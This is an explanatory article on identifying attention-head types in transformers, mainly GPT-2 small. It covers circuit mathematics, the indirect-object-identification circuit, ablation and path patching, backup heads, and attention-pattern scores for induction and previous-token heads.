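# Identifying types of attention head in transformer circuits from structural measures

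## Attention heads, circuits and the evidence for what a head does

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers have studied these 144 heads more closely than those of any other model. They label each head by layer and number, counting both from zero, so L9H6 (some authors write 9.6) is head 6 of layer 9.

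Some heads also have names that describe what they do. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects more than thirty, including retrieval heads, which locate a particular token in a long text, and successor heads, which take an ordinal term and produce the next one. The best-supported names come from experiments in which researchers interfere with a running model and record what stops working. These experiments take effort and each covers only one task, so it would be easier to identify a head's type from a number computed from its weights or attention, without interfering with the model. How far such a number can be trusted depends on what the head computes and what its name claims about it.

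### Inside one head

The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at every token position. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Each layer's attention heads read from the stream and add their outputs to it, and then an MLP (a block that processes each position separately) does the same. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

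Because each head's output is added to the residual stream, we can describe what a single head contributes. This is hard to see in standard code, which joins the results of a layer's 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own part of the matrix and adding the products.

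Each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions and has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are each 64 × 768 and project the stream down; the output matrix $W_O$ is 768 × 64 and projects back up. Elhage and colleagues group the four into two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad (768 \times 64)(64 \times 768) \rightarrow 768 \times 768$$

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V \qquad (768 \times 64)(64 \times 768) \rightarrow 768 \times 768$$

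The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. For a destination position *i* and a source position *j* at or before it, the attention score is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j / 8$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors at those positions and 8 is the square root of the head width. Softmax turns the scores for position *i* into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern.

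The second product, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends. The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position *i*. Once the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, this is a linear function of the stream, so one can study where a head attends separately from what it writes.

Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because everything in them passes through 64 dimensions. A head therefore reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream, and two heads can easily fail to interact at all. The equations also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each read. Most of it folds into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that varies with the input remains, and any measure that uses weights alone has to ignore it.

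### How heads combine

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head's output can affect a later head. In query composition, it changes the query at the destination position, and in key composition, it changes the keys that the query is matched against. Both alter the later head's attention pattern. In value composition, the earlier output becomes part of the content that the later head moves, and the two heads act in sequence like one combined head.

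The standard small example uses key composition. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it, so at "sat" it writes information about "cat" into the residual stream. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the final "cat" encodes "cat", and its key at "sat" encodes that "cat" came before. The query and key match, so the head attends to "sat". Its OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next word. In general, the two heads predict [B] after [A][B] … [A]. This works even on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English can't help.

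Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this arrangement in GPT-2 small. The two main heads feeding the keys of its induction heads were L4H11 and L2H2, which both attend mostly to the previous token. Real cases are often more complicated than the textbook pair. Elhage and colleagues first reported, with a diagram, that the induction heads in their two-layer model drew on a single earlier head. They later found a bug in the code behind the diagram. The corrected version showed two of the induction heads also drawing on a second head, which attends to the last several tokens.

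The pair also shows why a head's own behaviour can be a poor guide to its role. L4H11's part in induction depends on which later heads read its output. Somebody who looked only at its attention would see it attend one token back on nearly any text, and might conclude that it handles local grammar. This is why researchers are interested in circuits, which are subsets of a model's components, with the connections between them, that account for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked out the best-known one, which has 26 heads and produces "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

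### Observing a head and intervening on it

Evidence about what a head does comes from structural measures and interventions. Structural measures describe a head without changing the model. Examples include the share of attention it gives to the previous token, how strongly its OV circuit promotes the token it attends to, and how many later heads read its output. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the model's output.

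Ablation, the simplest intervention, replaces a head's output with something uninformative and measures how much worse the model does. The obvious replacement, zero, is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. If a head normally outputs a particular name, the average still indicates that the output is a name, but not which one.

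Ablating a single head is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing implementation that zeroed a 64-number slice of the attention layer's output. By that point the output matrix has already mixed all 12 heads, so the slice doesn't correspond to any one of them. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty scores were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two sets of scores had none of their top five heads in common.

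Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance the sentence above and a copy in which Mary, not John, gives the drink. The right answers are then "Mary" and "John".
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one head's output with the saved value.
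4. Record how far the answer moves towards that of the first prompt.

Everything the prompts share, such as the grammar and the shop, stays constant, so the result concerns only the difference between them. Copying from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the head is necessary for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree about the same head. If a behaviour needs two heads together, restoring only one does not restore the behaviour. If either head is enough, corrupting only one does no damage, so a head that matters can look unused. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in backup heads that take over when the usual ones are missing.

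Path patching narrows the intervention to one connection. It replaces the signal from a sending head to a chosen receiver while holding the other heads at their original values. This separates the sending head's direct effect on the receiver from effects that pass through other heads.

All of these need a measure of the output, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the main wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves this difference unchanged. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on such sentences is 3.56, and a prompt with exactly that difference makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it also detects heads that make the correct answer less likely. Heimersheim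 and Nanda note that the measure can mislead when the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

### Why researchers want the cheaper evidence

Saving compute is a weaker argument for structural measures than it sounds, although it is the usual one. Ablating heads one at a time takes one evaluation per head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Huang's entire pipeline, including controls, ran in 199 seconds on a desktop-class processor without a graphics card. Larger models can be tested with fast approximations. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), one of these, attribution patching, agreed closely with full activation patching (r = 0.983) and picked 95% of the same top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, a model with thousands of heads.

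There are many more connections between heads than heads to test. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with three routes between each pair, so there are 28,512 paths to patch. Wang and colleagues averaged each path-patching measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

A better argument for structural measures is that interventions need a task. Someone has to think of a behaviour, write the prompts and decide what counts as a correct answer, and the result holds only for prompts of that kind. A head stays unlabelled if nobody has thought to test what it does. Measures that use only the weights need no text, and those that use attention patterns can run on any text, so either can cover every head in a model, including those outside any known circuit.

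Past attempts to use observation in place of intervention give reason for caution, though. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review a debate that began when researchers treated attention patterns as explanations of what a model does. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different patterns could yield the same predictions. In the same year, Michel and colleagues reported that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones whose removal did the most harm. More recently, the 2026 study that tested attribution patching scored heads by how well they align with the human brain, and found that higher-scoring heads did not have larger patching effects. Each structural measure should therefore be checked against interventions, but these results don't discredit structural measures in general, since average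 attention and brain alignment are crude proxies that nobody designed to detect a specific role.

### What a functional label claims

Calling a head an induction head, or a name mover (a head that copies a name to the output), means claiming that it plays a particular role in a computation on some range of inputs. Showing that the head is important is not enough to establish that role. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses path patching to compare models of different languages, warns that the technique on its own "only identifies important heads".

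Huang tested induction with a minimal task in which the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. The heads whose removal did the most damage were L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10. Neither L5H5 nor L6H9 was among them, although Wang and colleagues found that both were among the five heads in the same model whose attention best fits the induction pattern. The most likely explanation is that early heads produce output that much of the network uses, so removing them disrupts many things at once, while induction heads can partly compensate for one another's removal. Huang's controls are consistent with the first part of this explanation. Removing the five heads did far more damage than removing random sets of five, but the evidence that it hurt copying more than arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078) and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

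Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (one can read the information out of the head's activity), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. A functional label is a claim about mechanistic role, but the evidence for the five heads only supports an intervention effect. A structural measure involves no intervention, so by itself it can't support a claim stronger than decodability.

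People leave out the range of inputs more often than any other part of a claim about what a head does. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability. They add that heads show these properties to varying degrees. A head can meet this definition and still serve another purpose on other inputs, which the label doesn't describe. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output signals that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this signal to steer attention away from that name.

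A structural measure should pick out all the heads that have a given role, and only those. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find L5H8, which they classed as a "fuzzy" induction head. It gives less than a tenth of its attention to the token where an induction head should attend, so a strict attention threshold would miss it. A measure can also pick out heads that lack the role. Elhage and colleagues judged from the weights that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Copying is half of what defines an induction head, but none of these 10 can be one, because the mechanism needs heads in two layers.

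## Getting reference labels by intervention: name movers and the IOI circuit

Checking a structural measure requires heads whose roles have already been established by other means. For GPT-2 small, these usually come from Wang and colleagues' study of how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the second clause. "John" is the subject and appears twice.

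Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100, with the two names in either order. Every name, place and object was a single token, so that positions lined up across sentences. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, and it gives the subject a higher probability than the right name on only 0.7% of the prompts. They proposed that the model follows a simple algorithm: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that is left.

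### Tracing the answer back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads behind this algorithm by path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. The method needs a second prompt with the same structure but no correct answer. They used sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so neither Alice nor Bob stands out as the recipient.

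To measure the connection from one head (the sender) to some later part of the model (the receiver), they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, holding every head at its saved original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. MLPs and layer normalisation recompute as usual. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
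3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond. Compare the logit difference with its normal value.

Step 2 freezes only the heads, so a change can still reach the receiver through MLPs. A "direct" effect in this work therefore means one that does not pass through any other head.

In the first round, the receiver was the final residual stream at "to", where the model makes its prediction. Patching L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference most, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. They were called negative name movers.

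Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that make the name movers attend to "Mary", using the name movers' queries as the receivers. They found four: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. At the token "to", these heads put an average of 51% of their attention on the second "John". When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

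The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", yet they steer the name movers away from the first one, so some earlier head must have written information about the first "John" at the position of the second. Wang and colleagues found four such heads by patching the S-inhibition heads' values. Two of them, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and were named duplicate-token heads. The other two, L5H5 and L6H9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", which is the induction pattern. Patching the keys of these induction heads revealed two heads one step earlier in the circuit, the previous-token heads L4H11 and L2H2.

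The last three heads on this part of the route act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. L0H10 attends to the first "John", and L5H8 and L5H9 attend to "went". All three spread some of their attention over other tokens, so Wang and colleagues labelled them "fuzzy" members of the duplicate-token and induction classes. L0H1 and L3H0 also affect these keys, but with the opposite sign to their effect on the values. A single score for a whole head would hide the fact that it can help the answer along one path and hurt it along another.

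An S-inhibition head might tell the name movers to avoid a word or to avoid a place. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences that altered one kind of information at a time. With the positions of the two names swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the positions kept and a random name substituted, it fell only to 2.45. Across all six combinations, a simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

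$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal is probably relative, since lengthening the opening of the sentence barely changed the result (3.56 before and 3.57 after). It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% of the damage that patching the S-inhibition heads did, while patching them from sentences where only the names changed did less than 8%.

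The full set of labels has seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Job on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", write that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write a similar position signal |
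| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | At "to", attend to the names and lower the logit of the one attended to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Make up for the name movers when these are missing |

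That makes 26 heads, the number in the November 2022 preprint. Wang and colleagues give 28 in two abstracts, one for a NeurIPS 2022 workshop version and one printed in the ICLR 2023 conference programme. Both abstracts keep the seven classes, but neither lists the heads, so readers can't tell from them which two differ. The head-by-head list has 26 entries, and later work on the circuit uses that set.

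### Confirming that name movers copy names

Path patching showed that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 directly raise the right answer. It did not show that they do this by copying a name, since a head could raise "Mary" in other ways, such as by lowering "John". Wang and colleagues therefore added two tests that involve no intervention.

At the final position, the three heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The more attention a head gives to a name on a particular prompt, the larger the component of its output in the direction that raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81 over 500 prompts).

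The other test is the copy score, which measures whether the head's OV circuit reproduces names in general:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix, to turn the result into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
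4. Check whether the original name is among the five highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which a name, passed through a head's OV matrix, is among the top five output tokens. All three name movers score above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For negative name movers, Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the calculation. A high score then means the head reliably lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The two negative heads score 98%, against 12% for an average head.

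These values are strong evidence of copying but weaker evidence of the heads' role, because the copy score assumes that a head attends to a name and doesn't test whether it does. A head that copies names perfectly but attends elsewhere on IOI prompts would score just as well. An average of up to 20% across heads also leaves room for quite a few other good copiers. Neither test would have been enough without the earlier path patching, but together the three pieces of evidence make the name movers the best-supported class in the circuit.

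### Testing the circuit as a whole

The evidence so far concerns individual heads or classes of heads. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the 26 heads together account for the behaviour. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names, and evaluated the circuit against three criteria.

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

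That number is weak evidence that the labels are right. Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit of only 13 heads, which leaves out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the complete circuit's. A circuit that omits both heads that oppose the answer and heads that support it can match the full model by accident, because the omissions offset each other.

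Completeness is a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should damage both equally. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the damaged circuit and the damaged model for many sets of removed heads. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes. They then searched greedily for the worst case, adding whichever head increased the difference most, and found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The complete circuit did about as badly on this search as the naive one. These sets mix heads from several classes (one consists of L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5 and L2H2), and nobody has explained well what they have in common. So the model has some way of doing the task that the 26 heads don't cover, and it shows only when particular combinations of heads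 are removed.

Wang and colleagues also tested minimality, meaning whether each head in the circuit is needed. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, such that removing this one as well changed the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing L8H10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Other effects were barely above the threshold, such as those of the backup heads L9H0 and L11H9, each of which lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41.

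The minimality score takes the absolute size of the change, so a head passes even if removing it improves performance. Removing a negative name mover is expected to improve performance, but removing the name mover L9H6 did so too. After L9H9 and L10H0 had been removed, removing L9H6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. From that experiment alone, L9H6 would look like a head that opposes the answer.

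Only attention heads have labels, yet ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. The circuit describes how information about names moves between positions, but leaves out much of the computation that prepares that information.

### Backup heads and what "important" means

The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they ran path patching again on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. Using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, they took the eight strongest heads that had an effect above 2% and no other label, and called them backup name movers.

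The eight heads all react to one particular ablation but are otherwise a mixed group. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like ordinary name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 prefers the first "John" and copies that, while L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

The negative heads also contribute to the recovery. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed when the name movers were removed, and attributed 39% of the total compensation to L10H7 and L11H10. These two heads lower the logit of a name that earlier components already predict, so they have less to suppress without the name movers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, L10H7 switched to supporting the right answer.

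Because of this compensation, no single number describes how important a name mover is. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers on their prompts reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, about 11%. Ablating them together with the eight backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Testing each group separately therefore understates its importance.

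Gong and colleagues then tested whether scores from the undamaged model could identify the backup heads. They measured each score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. The best score they tried on the intact model reached 0.665. Their own method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This method reached 0.941. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depth, and the result dropped to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to general damage.

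They also proved that a model can contain a completely dormant backup head and a useless head with the same activations, the same gradients and the same (zero) effect when each is ablated alone. No score built from those quantities can tell the two heads apart. The real backup heads aren't completely dormant, so the proof doesn't rule out finding them by structural measures. A measure based on weights could also work where one based on activations fails. But a measure that misses the backup heads may still describe the intact model fairly.

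Researchers disagree about whether "backup" describes a function in the first place. On the usual view, a backup head switches on when it detects that something is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They treat an ablation as one point on a scale. At 1 the ablated component has its normal output, at −1 it has its output from a paired prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it sits halfway between. If λ is the position on the scale, they claim that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

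$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with negative γ is a "counterweight". It always opposes the upstream signal, and its opposition weakens as the signal does, so under ablation it appears to compensate for the loss. A switch's response would instead stay flat until some threshold and then rise.

Most of their evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four models of seven to nine billion parameters, where 68 of 81 components followed the law. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights. That fits the negative heads well. The fit is less clear for the backup heads, because three of the ten heads don't follow the law and McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads compensate by a different mechanism from the negative heads. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, though, backup heads normally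 do something other than backing up, and they are called "backup name movers" only because of how researchers first noticed them.

### Prompts with both names repeated

The published algorithm removes names that occur more than once, so it gives no answer when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues used this to build difficult prompts, in which a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the two halves of the usual one. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence contained a third "John" instead of a second "Mary", the logit difference was 3.64, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. The algorithm correctly predicts that the model will do worse when both names are repeated, but it can't explain how the model still gets most of these prompts right.

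Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on prompts of this kind as well as the whole model. They called the version with two mentions of the right name DoubleIO and the version with three TripleIO. In TripleIO, "Mary" occurs more often than "John", so heads that suppress repeated names ought to push the model towards the wrong one. The average logit differences were:

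| Prompts | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

The circuit did far better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original circuit, only the second "John" feeds the duplicate-token heads. Researchers test the circuit by replacing every other route with an average, which removes the signal that "Mary" has also occurred twice. The isolated circuit can therefore suppress only "John", which happens to be the right name to suppress. In the whole model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the isolated circuit it favours "John" by more than two to one. Standard prompts didn't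 reveal the problem because they repeat only one name.

When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts, they found the same heads. No new name movers appeared, and the four S-inhibition heads again had the largest effect on the name movers' queries. Adding ten connections that carry the signal from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO to 1.621, about 77% of the model's. Adding ten more for the third "Mary" gave a similar result on TripleIO. The final circuits contain all 26 of the original heads, though partly because they were built by extending the original circuit.

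They partly explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the whole model, which keeps the suppression aimed at the correct name. L2H2, one of the previous-token heads, attends much more strongly to whichever name came first in the sentence, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. Nothing in the algorithm or the label "previous-token head" suggests this.

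Most of the labels fit these prompts better than the algorithm does. The name movers still copy names, and Nainani and colleagues rename the S-inhibition heads "inhibition heads" because these heads can suppress either repeated name. In the original prompts the subject was the only repeated name, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the heads suppressed the subject or any repeated name.

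### Using the labels as a standard

The labels differ in strength, and a test of a structural measure should take that into account. The three name movers and four S-inhibition heads are safe to use as positive examples. Path patching identified them on standard prompts and again on DoubleIO and TripleIO, and there are separate checks of what they do. L4H11, L5H5, L6H9, L0H1 and L3H0 are nearly as good, since they show the attention patterns their labels imply even on random repeated tokens. The labels for the fuzzy heads are weaker. L0H10, for example, doesn't stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens, and mostly attends to the current token in ordinary text. The backup heads are a poor standard because the threshold for including them is arbitrary and the name covers at least four kinds of behaviour.

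Testing a new measure against these labels can also be partly circular. Wang and colleagues found heads by intervention but often named them by looking at their attention, and they confirmed the name movers with a copying measure that uses mostly weights. A new measure based on attention to names, or on copying, will agree with the name-mover label partly because the label already includes those properties. Gong and colleagues had the same problem with backup heads, where a simple score that closely resembles the original selection procedure beat their own method, 0.971 to 0.941. S-inhibition heads are a fairer test because their label is based on how their output affects other heads' attention.

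The remaining 118 heads are unlabelled, but some could still have one of these roles. If a measure flags one of them as a name mover, the measure may be wrong, or the head may copy names in sentences nobody tested. The number of false positives counted against these labels is therefore an upper limit on the true number. The labelled heads also have effects outside the task, since most of the name movers, negative heads and backup heads affect next-token prediction on repeated random tokens.

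Finally, the classes are small. There are only three name movers and two previous-token heads, so a measure that misses one head misses a third or half of its class. A perfect score on one class is therefore weak evidence that the measure would find the same type of head in another model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer didn't attend to either name.

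## Scoring heads by where they attend

The most common shortcut for labelling heads is to measure where they attend. Researchers choose a position that a given type of head should attend to, average the attention each head gives that position, and label the heads whose average exceeds a threshold.

All these scores have the same form. Let $P$ be the set of position pairs $(i, j)$ for which a head of the given type should attend from $i$ back to $j$. Then

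$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the types differ only in which pairs they count. The usual test text is a start token followed by *n* random tokens and then the same *n* tokens again. The start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to *n*, and the second copy fills positions *n* + 1 to 2*n*.

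| Score | Position attended to from *i* | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | *i* − 1 | All positions after the start token |
| First-token | 0 | All positions after the start token |
| Duplicate-token | *i* − *n*, the earlier copy of the current token | The second copy |
| Induction, or prefix-matching | *i* − *n* + 1, the token after that earlier copy | The second copy |

### A worked example

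Suppose the random tokens are "fog", "cup" and "ten", so *n* = 3, and an invented head has the attention pattern below. Each row shows where one position attends, and blank cells mark later positions, which it can't attend to.

| From | start (0) | fog (1) | cup (2) | ten (3) | fog (4) | cup (5) | ten (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fog (1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | | | | | |
| cup (2) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | | |
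| ten (3) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | |
| fog (4) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | | |
| cup (5) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| ten (6) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

For the induction score, the second "fog" should attend to position 2, the second "cup" to position 3 and the second "ten" to position 4:

$$\text{induction} = \frac{0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4}{3} = 0.50$$

The first-token score averages the "start" column:

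$$\text{first-token} = \frac{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4}{6} \approx 0.58$$

The start token therefore gets the higher score, even though the head attends to the right token whenever there is a repeat. In the first copy there is nothing to match, but softmax makes every row sum to one, so the head must still attend to some token. If we count only the second copy, the first-token score drops to 0.33.

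### Choosing the text

Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to distinguish induction heads from heads that might attend to earlier words simply because those words would fit well as the next word. Both kinds of head would often attend to the same token in ordinary text, but when the tokens are random, none fits better than any other.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) draws random tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) instead shuffles the tokens of real documents, because some vocabulary entries hardly occur in training and models handle them oddly. When the random sequence is repeated exactly, the target is always the same distance back, so a head that attends a fixed number of positions back could get a perfect score without matching anything. The duplicate-token test in *Weights Read and Write Features*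 avoids this by shuffling the second copy.

Some evidence suggests that scores from random tokens carry over to real tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching on GPT-2 medium to find the heads that matter for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects. At the stage where duplicate-token and induction heads should act, the heads it found overlapped heavily with those that scored well on random repeated tokens.

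Ordinary text shows what a head does on the inputs the model was trained for, but the score then depends partly on what the text contains. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic for examining heads over a broad sample of text. One early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from the second part of a year to the first ("776" to "1" in 1776), from a later piece of a long word to an earlier piece ("ability" to "interpret"), and from a line break to the previous line break. The first two patterns usually count as previous-token attention and the third as duplicate-token attention. On ordinary text, these patterns would raise both of the head's scores, although it does not attend to previous tokens or duplicates in general.

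Labeling a head from its behavior on task prompts makes the label relevant to the task but less general. Earlier work at Anthropic had described another head in the same model as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the examples on which the head was most active. They now think it helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which entity is about to be mentioned.

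An average over many words can also hide a head's reaction to particular ones. In the colour task, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found that L19H15, a copying head, was overactive whenever the colour brown appeared, and this caused a large share of the model's errors.

### Baselines, thresholds and ties

A raw score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly. On the seven-token example, such a head would score about 0.17 for induction, so 0.50 is only three times this baseline. Two hundred tokens into a text, even attention gives each token about 0.005, so a fixed threshold is much easier to pass on short prompts.

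In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) instead used a ratio to search for heads that detect whether a token has occurred before. The ratio, called selectivity, is the attention a repeated token gives to its first occurrence divided by the attention an unrepeated token gives to a random earlier position. Because this ratio can be large when both numbers are tiny, Balogh also required that repeated tokens give their first occurrence more than 0.05 attention on average, and that fewer than 10% of them give it less than 0.01. In GPT-2 small, four heads passed, with selectivity between 51 and 146. The next head had a selectivity of 2.7, so any cut-off from 3 to 50 would have given the same four.

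Few cases are that clear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigns each head to its best-scoring class and then applies a selectivity cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 100 reduced the number of previous-token heads from 13 to 8 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 9 in OLMo 1B and from 12 to 8 in OLMoE. Selectivity also varies widely between heads. The top head in Pythia 1B has a selectivity of 98 million, while the third has 770. An attention weight can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 98 million probably comes more from a denominator close to zero than from a large difference in what the heads do.

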